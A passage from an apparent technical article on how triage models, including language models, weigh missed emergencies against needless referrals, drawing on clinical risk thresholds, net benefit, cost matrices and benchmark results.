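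The ranking result has the same weakness as the original study. All 64 emergencies come from the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, so a model needs to recognize only two illnesses to score well. The researchers also ran a broader analysis of 1,248 cases, which included the textbook emergencies and the cases they had first left out. In this analysis, 640 cases from 20 scenarios counted as emergencies. The models with high reasoning effort had areas under the curve of 0.88–0.94, which is lower but still good. However, this analysis counts "within 24–48 hours" as a miss even where the physicians had accepted it.

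The question format may also explain part of the difference in missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health could choose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", while the other models could only answer yes or no to sending the patient to the emergency room. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original four options, and the six models they tested missed only 17% of the emergencies. ChatGPT Health probably behaved differently from leading models, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

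When a prompt stated no priorities, every model gave missed emergencies more weight than needless referrals, but the inferred ratios varied widely between models and changed when the same model reasoned for longer. GPT-5-mini also weighted missed emergencies more heavily, which seems to conflict with ChatGPT Health's record. One possible explanation is that the inferred ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for most models. A model that underestimates the risk can fail to refer a true emergency even with a cautious ratio.

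Models can differ in how well they tell cases apart as well as in how cautious they are. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. ChatGPT-5.5 also had a slightly lower over-triage rate than the other two, at 5.3% of all answers against 6.7% and 7.3%. Greater caution alone should have raised that rate, which suggests that ChatGPT-5.5 was better at telling the cases apart, although each model had only 50 high-risk answers.

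### Stating the ratio in the prompt

If a model's default comes from an unstated preference, stating a preference should change its decisions. Yamin and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no question with seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. For the 10:1 ratio, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit in the prompt. They also told the model that it had training in decision analysis and should minimize the expected cost.

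With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to the emergency room, without making more needless referrals. In the broader set of cases, the increase was roughly 30%, and needless referrals rose only slightly. Across all the models, the prompts moved decisions along most of the ROC curve, up to a sensitivity of about 100%.

Lowering the threshold alone would normally have added false alarms. A system can avoid the extra false alarms if it starts below its ROC curve, where it makes poor use of its own probabilities. ChatGPT Health was in this position, because at its false-alarm rate of about 10% it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed.

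For this reason, the researchers caution that the implicit threshold does not explain the whole gap. The tool may not have followed a single, consistent trade-off. Results from the original test support this possibility. Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, 13% of recommendations shifted when a remark from a friend or relative was added, compared with 3% without it. About half of all shifts were toward less urgent care. A friend's reassurance would not change the recommendation if the tool applied a fixed threshold to a stable probability, though the remark may have changed the tool's estimate of the risk.

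Yamin and colleagues also could not reproduce ChatGPT Health. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact settings. The new experiments instead used GPT-5-mini, whose decisions matched the published ones better than those of any other model tested. They therefore cannot show that a stated ratio would have fixed ChatGPT Health.

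Models also differed in how closely they followed a stated ratio. With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds and stayed cautious even when instructed to avoid needless referrals. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their thresholds in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios such as 100. Giving the models the threshold instead of the penalties for the two errors produced similar results.

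### Models that encode costs without following them

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported much weaker effects in four older open-weight models, two from Qwen 2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. Because the weights were available, they could examine the models' internal workings as well as their answers. They used the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset, with eight entries per woman, such as age, blood sugar and body mass index. The models had to rate each woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW.

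The prompts stated 11 ratios, from a missed diabetes case being 20 times as serious as a false alarm to a false alarm being 20 times as serious as a missed case. The researchers worded each ratio in three ways, one of which was "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert." A model that understands the ratio should respond the same way to all three wordings.

The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes could identify which women developed diabetes about as well as conventional prediction methods, with an area under the curve of 0.81–0.83. They could also distinguish prompts that treated misses as worse from those that treated false alarms as worse. In the early layers, they may have detected this only from the prompts' different wording, but both kinds of information were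 also readable in the layers where the models formed their answers.

The mirror test checked whether the models used the size of the costs correctly. HIGH should become more likely when the cost of a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and less likely when the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a miss. A model that only reacts to the larger number would shift in the same direction both times. To pass, a model had to shift in the right direction for most patients in both comparisons.

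Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed. The table shows those two and two that failed. Each figure is the average factor by which the odds of HIGH changed, calculated from the log-odds that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model and wording | Misses become more costly (should be above 1) | False alarms become more costly (should be below 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original wording | 2.0 | 0.78 | Pass |
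| Qwen 2.5 32B, original wording | 1.6 | 0.51 | Pass |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original wording | 1.3 | 1.3 | Fail |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, "missed diagnosis" wording | 0.23 | 1.1 | Fail |

The smaller Qwen model moved toward HIGH by the same amount whichever error was made more serious, which suggests that it was reacting to the number alone. The larger model shifted its answers to avoid the more serious error under the original wording but did the opposite under another. When told under that second wording that a missed diagnosis was more serious, it became less likely to answer HIGH for all but two of the 768 women.

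Only the same two combinations passed a second test, which checked whether a patient's odds of HIGH tended to rise and fall in the right order across the intermediate ratios. The count of two depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. With costs of 2 and 10 instead of 2 and 20, Llama 3.1 70B moved in the right directions on average under all three wordings. Neither test measures whether a model responds by the right amount.

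In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used the ChatGPT Health vignettes and found a similar gap between information and answer in three small open-weight models. A probe of the models' activity while they processed a vignette could identify the emergencies almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.95–1.00. The signal was weaker when the models selected an answer letter. As in the diabetes study, being able to read the signal does not prove that the models use it.

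The results of Yamin and colleagues conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they first appear to. The models that followed stated costs well were mostly newer and could reason before answering. Liu and colleagues tested no reasoning models and allowed only one-word answers. When Yamin and colleagues switched reasoning off, several of their models also stopped responding properly to stated costs. An expected-cost calculation may be easier to do in several written steps than in one.

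The prompts also differed. Yamin and colleagues listed the two costs and told the model to minimize their expected total. Liu and colleagues added one sentence about costs and then asked for a risk category. A model could reasonably read "HIGH risk" as a statement about probability, which costs should not affect. "Go to the emergency room" is an action, so its costs clearly matter. However, Yamin and colleagues used only one wording for their cost ratios, so their models might also have failed on a paraphrased instruction. A fair comparison would give both sets of models the same cases, question and wordings, with and without reasoning.

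### Where the defaults come from

Neither study shows which training reward produced these defaults, because neither compared a model before and after training with a known reward. Yamin and colleagues prompted finished commercial and open-weight models, and Liu and colleagues examined finished open-weight models.

These defaults do not point to one cause. A reward that ignores the severity of errors could explain why ChatGPT Health tends not to send people to the emergency room, but so could its hidden instructions or a shortage of extreme cases in training. Liu and colleagues' models erred toward caution. Without being told how serious each type of error was, they caught 88–98% of the women who developed diabetes, but also labeled 51–72% of the others HIGH.

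A more direct test would be to ask the same model Yamin and colleagues' two questions before and after reinforcement learning. If the probabilities stayed the same and the inferred ratio fell, the training would have made the model less cautious. If the ratio stayed the same and the probabilities of true emergencies fell, it would have made the model worse at recognizing danger.

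## How much worse is a missed emergency than a needless referral?

A developer who wants a model to treat the two errors differently has to decide how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. The developer can't take this ratio from current models, because their implicit ratios vary widely and nobody chose them. Doctors haven't agreed on a ratio either, but they have published rules about how much risk they will accept when sending a patient home. Some of these rules imply ratios ranging from about 50 into the thousands.

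### Limits on one patient's risk

A rule can be converted into a ratio if it limits each individual patient's risk. For a limit of *t*, the ratio is (1 − *t*) / *t*, provided that doctors consider sending a patient home and referring them equally good at that risk. The American College of Cardiology guideline sets such a limit, since patients whose risk of death or a major cardiac event is below 1% may need no further urgent heart tests. This limit gives a ratio of 99 to 1.

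The ratio of 99 is an upper limit. The guideline lets doctors stop testing when the risk is below 1%, which makes sense only if a miss is at most about 99 times as bad as needless testing. The ratio is exactly 99 only if testing also becomes worthwhile as soon as the risk passes 1%.

Two other thresholds come from Pauker and Kassirer's method, which weighs the harm of needless testing against the harm of untreated disease. Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, calculated that testing for an acute coronary syndrome does not benefit patients whose risk is below 2%. Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, cite a threshold of 1.8% for a clot in the lung. Below that risk, a positive blood test would lead to a CT scan that does more harm than good on average.

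Many clinicians want far less risk. In *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (2022), Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues asked 126 people at an emergency medicine conference what 30-day risk of such an event they would accept when discharging a patient with suspicious symptoms. Half chose 0.01% or 0.1%.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
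| Calculated threshold, acute coronary syndrome | 2% | 49 |
| Calculated threshold, clot in the lung | 1.8% | 55 |
| Cardiology guideline, chest pain | 1% | 99 |
| Half of the surveyed clinicians, chest pain | 0.01–0.1% | 999–9,999 |

The survey is small and its participants volunteered, so the last row may not represent the profession. It may also include harm to the doctor, such as being sued. Samuels and colleagues note that missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims, and that more than 90% of physicians think fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order more tests. A ratio for training a chatbot should arguably leave that fear out.

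The conversion also depends on what counts as an emergency. "Major cardiac events" include procedures to reopen an artery, which made up 58% of the events in one study that Samuels and colleagues cite. If only death and heart attack counted, a 1% limit on all events would mean a limit of about 0.42% on those two, and the ratio would rise from 99 to about 237.

The ratio also depends on what counts as a referral. The chest-pain rules apply to patients who have already reached a doctor, and the choice is whether to do more tests. With a chatbot, the choice is whether the patient should see a doctor at all. If that first visit is cheaper and safer than the later tests, the ratio is higher for the same missed heart attack.

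Published "miss rates" are harder to convert because the phrase has several meanings. In Kline and colleagues' trial of their method on 7,059 patients, 1,670 fell below the 2% threshold, and 28 of these had an acute coronary syndrome. The miss rate is 1.7% among the patients who would have been sent home under the method, but 4.7% among the 601 patients who had the syndrome.

A limit on the average risk of patients sent home is also looser than a limit on each patient's risk. Suppose a clinic sends home 900 patients with a 0.5% risk and 100 with a 5.5% risk. Their average risk is 1%, but a doctor who is just willing to discharge the riskier group is treating a missed emergency as about 17 times as bad as a needless referral. The emergency physicians' policy, ACEP's *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, is ambiguous in this way because it states that a low HEART score predicts a miss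 rate of 0% to 2%, which describes a group and does not set a limit for each patient.

### Why a pair of error rates gives no ratio

Ambulance crews face a similar choice when they decide whether an injured patient needs a major trauma center. Gianola, Castellini and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma*, describe the American College of Surgeons' targets. In 2006 the college accepted over-triage of 25–50% to keep under-triage below 5%. In 2014 it narrowed the over-triage range to 25–35%.

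Dividing the over-triage rate by the under-triage rate would mean little, because the number of needless trips for each missed major injury also depends on how common major injuries are. Suppose crews miss 5% of patients with major injuries (under-triage) and make needless trips for 35% of the rest (over-triage). If 100 of 1,000 injured patients have major injuries, the crews miss 5 and make 315 needless trips, or 63 for each miss. If 400 do, they miss 20 and make 210 needless trips, or about 10 for each miss.

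Even the counts don't show how many more false alarms it would take to catch one more patient. At the best point on the ROC curve, the ratio of the harm from a missed emergency to the harm from a needless referral equals the odds against an emergency divided by the slope of the curve. With 100 major injuries per 1,000 patients, the odds are 9 to 1. If raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point would raise sensitivity by 0.1 points, the implied ratio is 90. If it would raise sensitivity by 0.5 points, the ratio is 18.

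This calculation also assumes that the committee picked a point that real systems can reach. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no inclusive trauma system meets either the American limit of 5% under-triage or the Dutch limit of 10% while keeping over-triage acceptable. Gianola and colleagues list several triage tools that researchers tested on the same 154,476 patients. The most cautious tool missed 3.6% of major injuries but over-triaged 83% of the other patients, while the least cautious over-triaged 8% and missed 67% of major injuries.

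A proposed change to an existing rule is more informative, because it shows how many errors of one kind would be avoided for each additional error of the other. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* estimated the effects of such changes at a Swiss trauma center. The center's criteria called out the trauma team for all car and truck passengers in certain accidents. Dropping this criterion would have avoided 257 needless alarms and missed eight additional severe injuries, or about 32 needless alarms avoided for each additional miss. Requiring a deeper loss of consciousness before an alarm would have avoided only 28 needless alarms and missed nine additional injuries, or about three for each miss. A hospital that drops the first criterion but leaves the second alone is acting as if a miss were between 3 and 32 times as bad as a needless alarm.

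The average number of needless referrals per emergency caught can easily be mistaken for the number worth accepting to catch one more. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors, and three-quarters wanted at most 50 needless referrals for each acute coronary syndrome found. That limit is an average, and easy cases pull the average down, so it doesn't imply a ratio of 50. At a ratio of 100, the invented chest-pain model in the opening section makes 294 needless referrals and catches 19 emergencies, an average of about 15 per emergency. But lowering its cutoff from 9% to 1% adds 216 needless referrals and catches only four more emergencies, or 54 needless referrals for each.

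### What belongs in each cost

Missing an emergency does only as much harm as a referral would have prevented, which can be much less than the harm of the disease. For heart attacks, the preventable harm seems large enough to justify caution, since patients whom emergency departments wrongly send home die at nearly twice the rate of those who are admitted. Some of them would have died in hospital too, so only the excess deaths should count when weighing a missed emergency against a needless referral.

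The benefit of finding small clots in the lung is less clear. Freund and colleagues report that the use of CT scans for suspected clots rose as much as 15-fold in 15 years and doctors diagnosed more clots, but the number of deaths from them did not fall. Many of the extra clots may have been too small to need treatment. Counting each one as an averted disaster would make the ratio too high.

A needless referral can also lead to further harms. Estimates of the cancer risk from one CT scan for a lung clot vary widely. *Four-Year Cumulative Radiation Exposure in Patients Undergoing Computed Tomography Angiography* cites one estimate of 150 extra cancer deaths per million people scanned, and another of one cancer for every 330 women and one for every 880 men scanned at age 20. The contrast dye causes a severe reaction in about 0.1% of people, according to *Knowledge Translation of the PERC Rule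 for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*. Scans also turn up incidental findings and false positives that lead to more tests, as *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* notes.

These harms can outweigh the benefit in very low-risk patients. Freund and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate by Newman and Schriger for 10,000 patients a checklist had already classed as very unlikely to have a clot. Testing them all would find about 30 clots but cause about 73 serious complications, 36 of them fatal. By these central estimates, testing would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if every clot would otherwise have been fatal. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 4 to 69 deaths from testing.

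Most needless referrals do much less damage than a missed emergency, since many patients leave after an electrocardiogram and a blood test. But their costs add up. According to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, Americans spend an estimated $10–13 billion a year on emergency evaluations of chest pain, although fewer than 10% of the patients have an acute coronary syndrome. Patients who are admitted also risk infection. Samuels and colleagues cite a 2014 government report in which 4% of inpatients caught at least one infection in hospital.

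Needless referrals can also harm other patients. Gianola and colleagues link over-triage of minor injuries to more adverse events among other patients in the same hospital. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) describes emergency departments so full of people waiting for repeat heart tests that hospitals have opened units for them. The harm from one more referral therefore depends on how many other patients arrive. A penalty for needless referrals that is right for a small pilot may be too low for a chatbot with millions of users, if its advice fills the waiting rooms.

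People may also stop heeding a warning that is usually wrong. If a chatbot sends someone to hospital three times for heartburn, they may stay home the fourth time, when it is a heart attack. This effect is hard to quantify, but it should be counted among the harms of over-caution because needless referrals can lead to missed emergencies.

### Who should choose the ratio

The harms of a missed emergency and a needless referral vary between places and patients, so one ratio between them is unlikely to suit every clinic. A needless referral does more harm when the hospital is a day's journey away or has no free beds. Radiation from an unnecessary scan is a greater concern for a patient aged 20 than for one aged 80. A delay of a few hours may be fatal in meningitis but harmless in many other conditions that still need hospital care.

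Researchers can estimate probabilities and harms from data, but someone still has to decide how much a day in hospital matters compared with a small chance of death. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that science cannot settle the acceptable balance between misses and referrals, and they call for a debate that includes people outside medicine. But they did not involve patients in their own survey, because they considered patients' input irrelevant to a study of doctors' attitudes.

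Patients might choose differently from their doctors. The committee behind the American emergency physicians' policy considered a 2% miss rate more realistic than the 1% most doctors aim for, because at that level further testing might do more harm than good. ACEP Now adds that patients who share in the decision may accept an even higher risk. In a published comment, the physician Jerry Jones called it hypocritical to talk patients into a risk the doctor wouldn't be comfortable with. His objection to persuading patients is fair, but it doesn't justify overruling a patient who understands the risk and prefers to go home.

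A hospital that buys a triage system can decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, and set that ratio to suit its own beds and patients, preferably after asking some of those patients. No hospital sets the ratio for a consumer chatbot, so the developer in effect chooses it for everyone. The developer may be blamed for a death but doesn't bear the burden of a crowded waiting room, which is a reason to expect the ratio to be too high. Publishing the ratio would at least let doctors and patients dispute it.

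### When the best policy is to refer everyone

Jones also argued that doctors should aim to miss no cardiac events, even if that is unattainable. Taken literally, this makes a missed event infinitely worse than a needless referral. But a model will refer everyone long before that, once the referral threshold falls below the lowest risk it can identify. If its safest recognizable patients have a risk of 0.4%, it will refer everyone when a miss counts as more than 249 times as bad as a needless referral.

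Some of the clinicians in the survey may already be past this point. Samuels and colleagues cite a 30-day risk of 0.4% for patients graded low-risk by the HEART pathway, which adds a second troponin test to the HEART score, and 0.54% for those graded low-risk by EDACS, a similar tool. A doctor who insists on a risk below 0.1% could not send anyone home based on either result. Harskamp and colleagues likewise conclude that Dutch family doctors, using clinical judgment alone, could miss fewer than 1% only by referring almost every patient with chest pain.

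A reward with such a high ratio would also train the model poorly. The model would get its best available score, and never miss an emergency, by answering "go to hospital" regardless of symptoms. Using symptoms would not raise that score unless the model became good enough to identify patients below the threshold.

A better model can postpone this outcome without changing the ratio. Kline and colleagues compared their method, which looks up past patients with the same features, with an older formula. Their method put 1,670 patients below the 2% threshold, while the older formula put only 244 there. The actual rates of acute coronary syndrome in the two groups were almost the same, at 1.7% and 1.6%. Improving how well models recognize safe patients may therefore do more good than arguing over whether the ratio should be 50 or 100.

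### Setting a minimum sensitivity instead

A designer can avoid naming a ratio by setting a minimum share of emergencies that the system must catch and choosing the policy that meets it with the fewest needless referrals. The surgeons' 5% limit on under-triage is such a target. In the invented chest-pain model, requiring the system to catch at least 75% of emergencies leads to 78 needless referrals per 1,000 patients, and requiring at least 95% leads to 294.

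A minimum such as "catch at least 95% of emergencies" implies a ratio of how many wasted visits equal one missed heart attack, although people may find the minimum easier to agree on than the ratio. The same minimum gives missed emergencies more weight in clinics where they are rarer. The odds against an emergency are 49 to 1 if emergencies make up 2% of patients, and 9 to 1 if they make up 10%. For the same point on the same ROC curve, the implied ratio is therefore more than five times as high in the first clinic as in the second.

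A minimum for overall sensitivity can also hide failures on the rarest emergencies. A system that catches all 95 heart attacks in a sample and misses all five aortic dissections has a sensitivity of 95%. Separate minimums for each can't-miss diagnosis would prevent this, but the designer needs enough cases of each to measure its sensitivity. With 20 emergencies in a test set, one miss changes sensitivity by five percentage points. A minimum of 100% usually brings back the policy of referring everyone.

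### Net benefit

Once someone has chosen a ratio, net benefit gives a single score for comparing policies. It counts the emergencies caught and subtracts the needless referrals, after shrinking them according to their cost:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

TP is the number of emergencies caught, FP the number of needless referrals, N the number of patients and *t* the referral threshold. The factor *t* / (1 − *t*) equals 1 divided by the cost ratio. Gianola and colleagues give the example of a trauma center with a threshold of 0.2, which accepts four needless arrivals for each major injury it receives, so each needless arrival counts as 0.25.

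The table applies the formula to the invented chest-pain model, with 20 emergencies among 1,000 patients. Scores are per 1,000 patients, so a score of 16 is as good as catching 16 emergencies with no needless referrals.

| Policy | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refer above 50% risk | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Refer above 9% risk | 7.2 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
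| Refer above 1% risk | −10.4 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| Refer everyone | −78.0 | 10.2 | 19.0 |

At a ratio of 100, the 1% cutoff has a net benefit of 19 − 294/100, or about 16.1, while referring everyone has a net benefit of 20 − 980/100, or 10.2. At a ratio of 1,000, referring everyone scores higher than all three cutoffs. Ranking policies by net benefit always gives the same order as ranking them by their total penalties for both errors, but net benefit also makes it easy to see whether a model does better than the two policies that need no model.

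Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. This is useful when people disagree about the ratio, because one model may be best across the whole range they consider reasonable. If the curves cross within that range, the best model depends on which ratio is chosen.

Real triage tools can do worse than sending everyone to a trauma center. Gianola and colleagues judged a French system called TRENAU the most reliable at finding severe injuries in adults. Of 2,572 patients, 1,185 had severe injuries. TRENAU missed 8.5% of these and over-triaged 58.8% of the other patients. Compared with sending everyone, it would miss about 101 severe injuries and save about 571 needless trips, so it is the better choice only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a needless trip. The tool looks weak partly because nearly half of these patients were severely injured, so sending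 everyone would cause unusually few needless trips.

### Expected Deployment Cost in IyawoBench

Triage with three levels of urgency needs a table of penalties instead of one ratio. Gabriel and Olawuyi used the following table to score models on their 200 Nigerian fever vignettes.

| Correct level | Model says "treat here" | Model says "refer today" | Model says "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
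| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The Expected Deployment Cost is the average penalty per vignette. The penalty is 20 for keeping an emergency at the local clinic and 3 for sending a mild case to hospital immediately. The ratio is about 7, far below the 49 to 99 of the chest-pain rules. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their penalties illustrative and say that each health system would need to set its own.

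They also scored the models under two other sets of penalties, and under both, a rule that ignores the patient did about as well as the best model or better. When missed emergencies were penalized extremely heavily and over-referral lightly, the rule "always refer now" had the lowest penalty, 0.70, compared with 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the penalties assumed nearly full hospitals, Llama 3.1 8B did best at 1.31, even though it tended to tell patients with emergencies to go later that day. The rule "always refer today" scored 1.33.

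Using the penalties in the table, Gabriel and Olawuyi report that Llama 3.3 70B scored best at 1.86, just ahead of Claude at 1.91. Those scores do not follow from the table. Claude classified all 100 emergencies correctly. Of the 60 patients who should have gone to hospital that day, it sent 51 immediately and kept four at the clinic, for a total penalty of 122. It also referred 19 of the 40 mild cases, which adds 19 to 57 depending on how urgently it referred them. Claude's average penalty is therefore 0.7 to 0.9.

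The table below repeats this calculation for the other models. The last column keeps each model's error rates but uses the patient mix from *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which labeled 300 messages from an online doctor service by urgency. Only 8.7% were emergencies, even though the sampling favored urgent messages, and 12.3% needed a clinician within two days.

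| Policy | Published cost | Recalculated cost | Cost with the online mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.91 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.86 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 3.8 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Always refer now | – | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Claude ranks first in the recalculation. *IyàwóBench* (2026), which introduced the vignettes, discloses that its author's triage platform runs on Claude Sonnet, but its published ranking does not favor that model.

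The mix of patients makes an even larger difference. Half of the vignettes are emergencies, which makes "always refer now" look acceptable and Llama 3.1 8B look very poor. With the online mix, referring everyone immediately becomes the worst of the four policies, and Llama 3.1 8B incurs about the same penalty as the others. People writing to a doctor online differ from Nigerian clinic patients with fever, so the last column doesn't predict what would happen in practice. It does show that choosing the penalties isn't enough, because the same penalties can favor different models when the patients change.

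### How models err in AcuityBench

*AcuityBench* measures both kinds of error on a broader set of cases. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues combined five public collections of vignettes, patient messages and chatbot conversations, and sorted the cases into the same four levels of urgency as the ChatGPT Health test. Where the original labels did not fit, five emergency physicians independently rated each case. The main comparison covers 12 models and 527 cases with one clearly correct level.

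Each model answered every case five times in two formats. It either chose a level or wrote a normal reply, which GPT-4.1 then sorted into a level. The table shows six of the models, with errors as a percentage of all 527 cases.

| Model | Over-triage, chosen level | Under-triage, chosen level | Over-triage, free text | Under-triage, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 25.6 |
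| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 16.5 | 3.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 35.7 |

When they chose a level, most models over-triaged more often than they under-triaged. The gap is wider when each error is measured against the cases where it was possible. A model could over-triage only 265 of the 527 cases, because the rest were emergencies, but it could under-triage 450. A model with 53 errors in each direction would therefore have over-triaged 20% of the cases it could and under-triaged 12%.

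A less accurate model can be the better choice if it under-triages less often. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right triage level most often, in 85% of cases, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini's under-triage rate was 4.6 percentage points lower, while its over-triage rate was 10.5 points higher. If all errors in the same direction are equally bad, Gemini's errors do less harm overall when an under-triage error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as an over-triage error.

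In free text, all 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more. When a model's two answers differed, the free-text one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. In emergencies, models often began by suggesting that the patient call the doctor or visit urgent care, and only later listed reasons to go to the emergency room. Some of this shift may come from the scoring, since a patient who reads to the end would see the warning. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the two human raters on 75–84% of a sample of replies, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (73%).

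When under-triage and over-triage errors count equally, several models did better writing free text, the kind of reply a chatbot user would see, than choosing a triage level. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, went from 71% correct when choosing a level to 78% in free text. But if one under-triage error counts at least four times as much as one over-triage error, all 12 models had a lower weighted error total when they chose a level.

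## Unequal costs in the reward: diagnosis tables and urgency levels

One cost ratio is enough when a model can only refer a patient or not. A model that names one of seven skin diseases, or picks one of five urgency levels, can make many more kinds of error, and the reward needs a score for each. Designers have used tables of scores for diagnoses and formulas for urgency levels. Either can make a model more or less cautious than its designer intended.

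### The cost matrix

A cost matrix has a row for each true condition and a column for each possible answer. Each cell holds the cost of giving that answer to a patient with that condition. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to use the matrix to choose an answer. The average cost of an answer is the sum of the costs in its column, each multiplied by the probability of that condition. The best answer has the lowest average cost, even if it is probably wrong.

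Elkan gives two checks for a sensible matrix. First, the wrong answer should cost more than the right one for the same patient. If a needless referral cost no more than correctly advising rest, the best policy would be to refer everyone. Second, no answer should cost at least as much as some other answer for every type of patient, because the model would then never need to give it. Suppose a designer sets a cost of 100 for telling an emergency patient either to rest or to see a doctor this week, and a cost of 1 for sending a healthy patient to a doctor this week. The middle option, "this week", is then never better than "rest".

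The decision depends only on the differences within each row. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding the same amount to every cell for one true condition changes no decision. This makes the cost ratio easy to misread when a reward mixes bonuses and penalties, as in this invented example:

| True condition | Model refers | Model advises rest |
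|---|---|---|
| Emergency | +1 | −10 |
| No emergency | −1 | +1 |

A miss scores 11 points less than the right answer, and a needless referral scores 2 points less. This ratio of 5.5 to 1 puts the referral threshold at about 15%. The penalties alone have a ratio of 10 to 1, which would put the threshold at about 9%.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known bank loan dataset, the cost is 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for right decisions. Elkan calls this incoherent, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was. The mistake distorts the bank's total more than its decisions, since the difference between lending and refusing is still right for each kind of customer. Similarly, medical costs that count every right decision as zero can show which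 advice is better for a patient, but not that patients at a clinic full of heart attacks suffer more harm than those at a clinic full of strained muscles.

### Reweighting cases instead of errors

A designer can sometimes leave the reward alone and change the training cases. Elkan proved a formula for two classes. If a learning method normally uses the threshold p₀ and the designer wants the threshold p\*, the number of non-emergencies in the training set should be multiplied by

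p\* / (1 − p\*) × (1 − p₀) / p₀.

A method that counts all errors equally has a threshold of 1/2, so the second fraction is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 divided by the cost ratio. If the ratio is 10, the designer keeps one non-emergency in ten, or keeps them all and gives each a tenth of the weight. A set of exam questions with too many emergencies has the same effect by accident.

Elkan nevertheless advised against relying on this method, because changing the mix of cases has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two common kinds of model at the time. Elkan recommended learning probabilities from the original data and applying the costs afterwards. The argument depends on how those models work, so it doesn't show whether reweighting would work for a language model.

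With three or more classes, reweighting may be impossible even in principle. Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, show that the weights of any two classes should have the same ratio as the costs of mistaking each for the other. Often no single set of weights satisfies every pair, as with the penalties that Gabriel and Olawuyi used for Nigerian fever cases. Mistaking an emergency for a same-day case costs 8 and the reverse costs 2, so emergencies should have 4 times the weight of same-day cases. Same-day cases should have 5 times the weight of mild ones. Emergencies should therefore have 20 times the weight of mild cases, but the costs of mistaking those two for each other give a ratio of 20/3, or about 7.

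One example shows why weighting the cases fails here. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of an emergency and a 90% chance of a mild illness. The average penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for treatment at the clinic, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for immediate referral, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 for referral later that day. Referral later that day is therefore the best choice, even though it is certainly not the correct level. A model trained to name the correct level would never choose it, however the designer weights the cases.

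Zhou and Liu also tested reweighting on 20 datasets. When no set of weights could match the costs, the usual method did significantly better than ignoring costs on only seven datasets. Splitting each problem into pairs of classes and reweighting each pair separately did better on 17.

### A reward table for skin lesions

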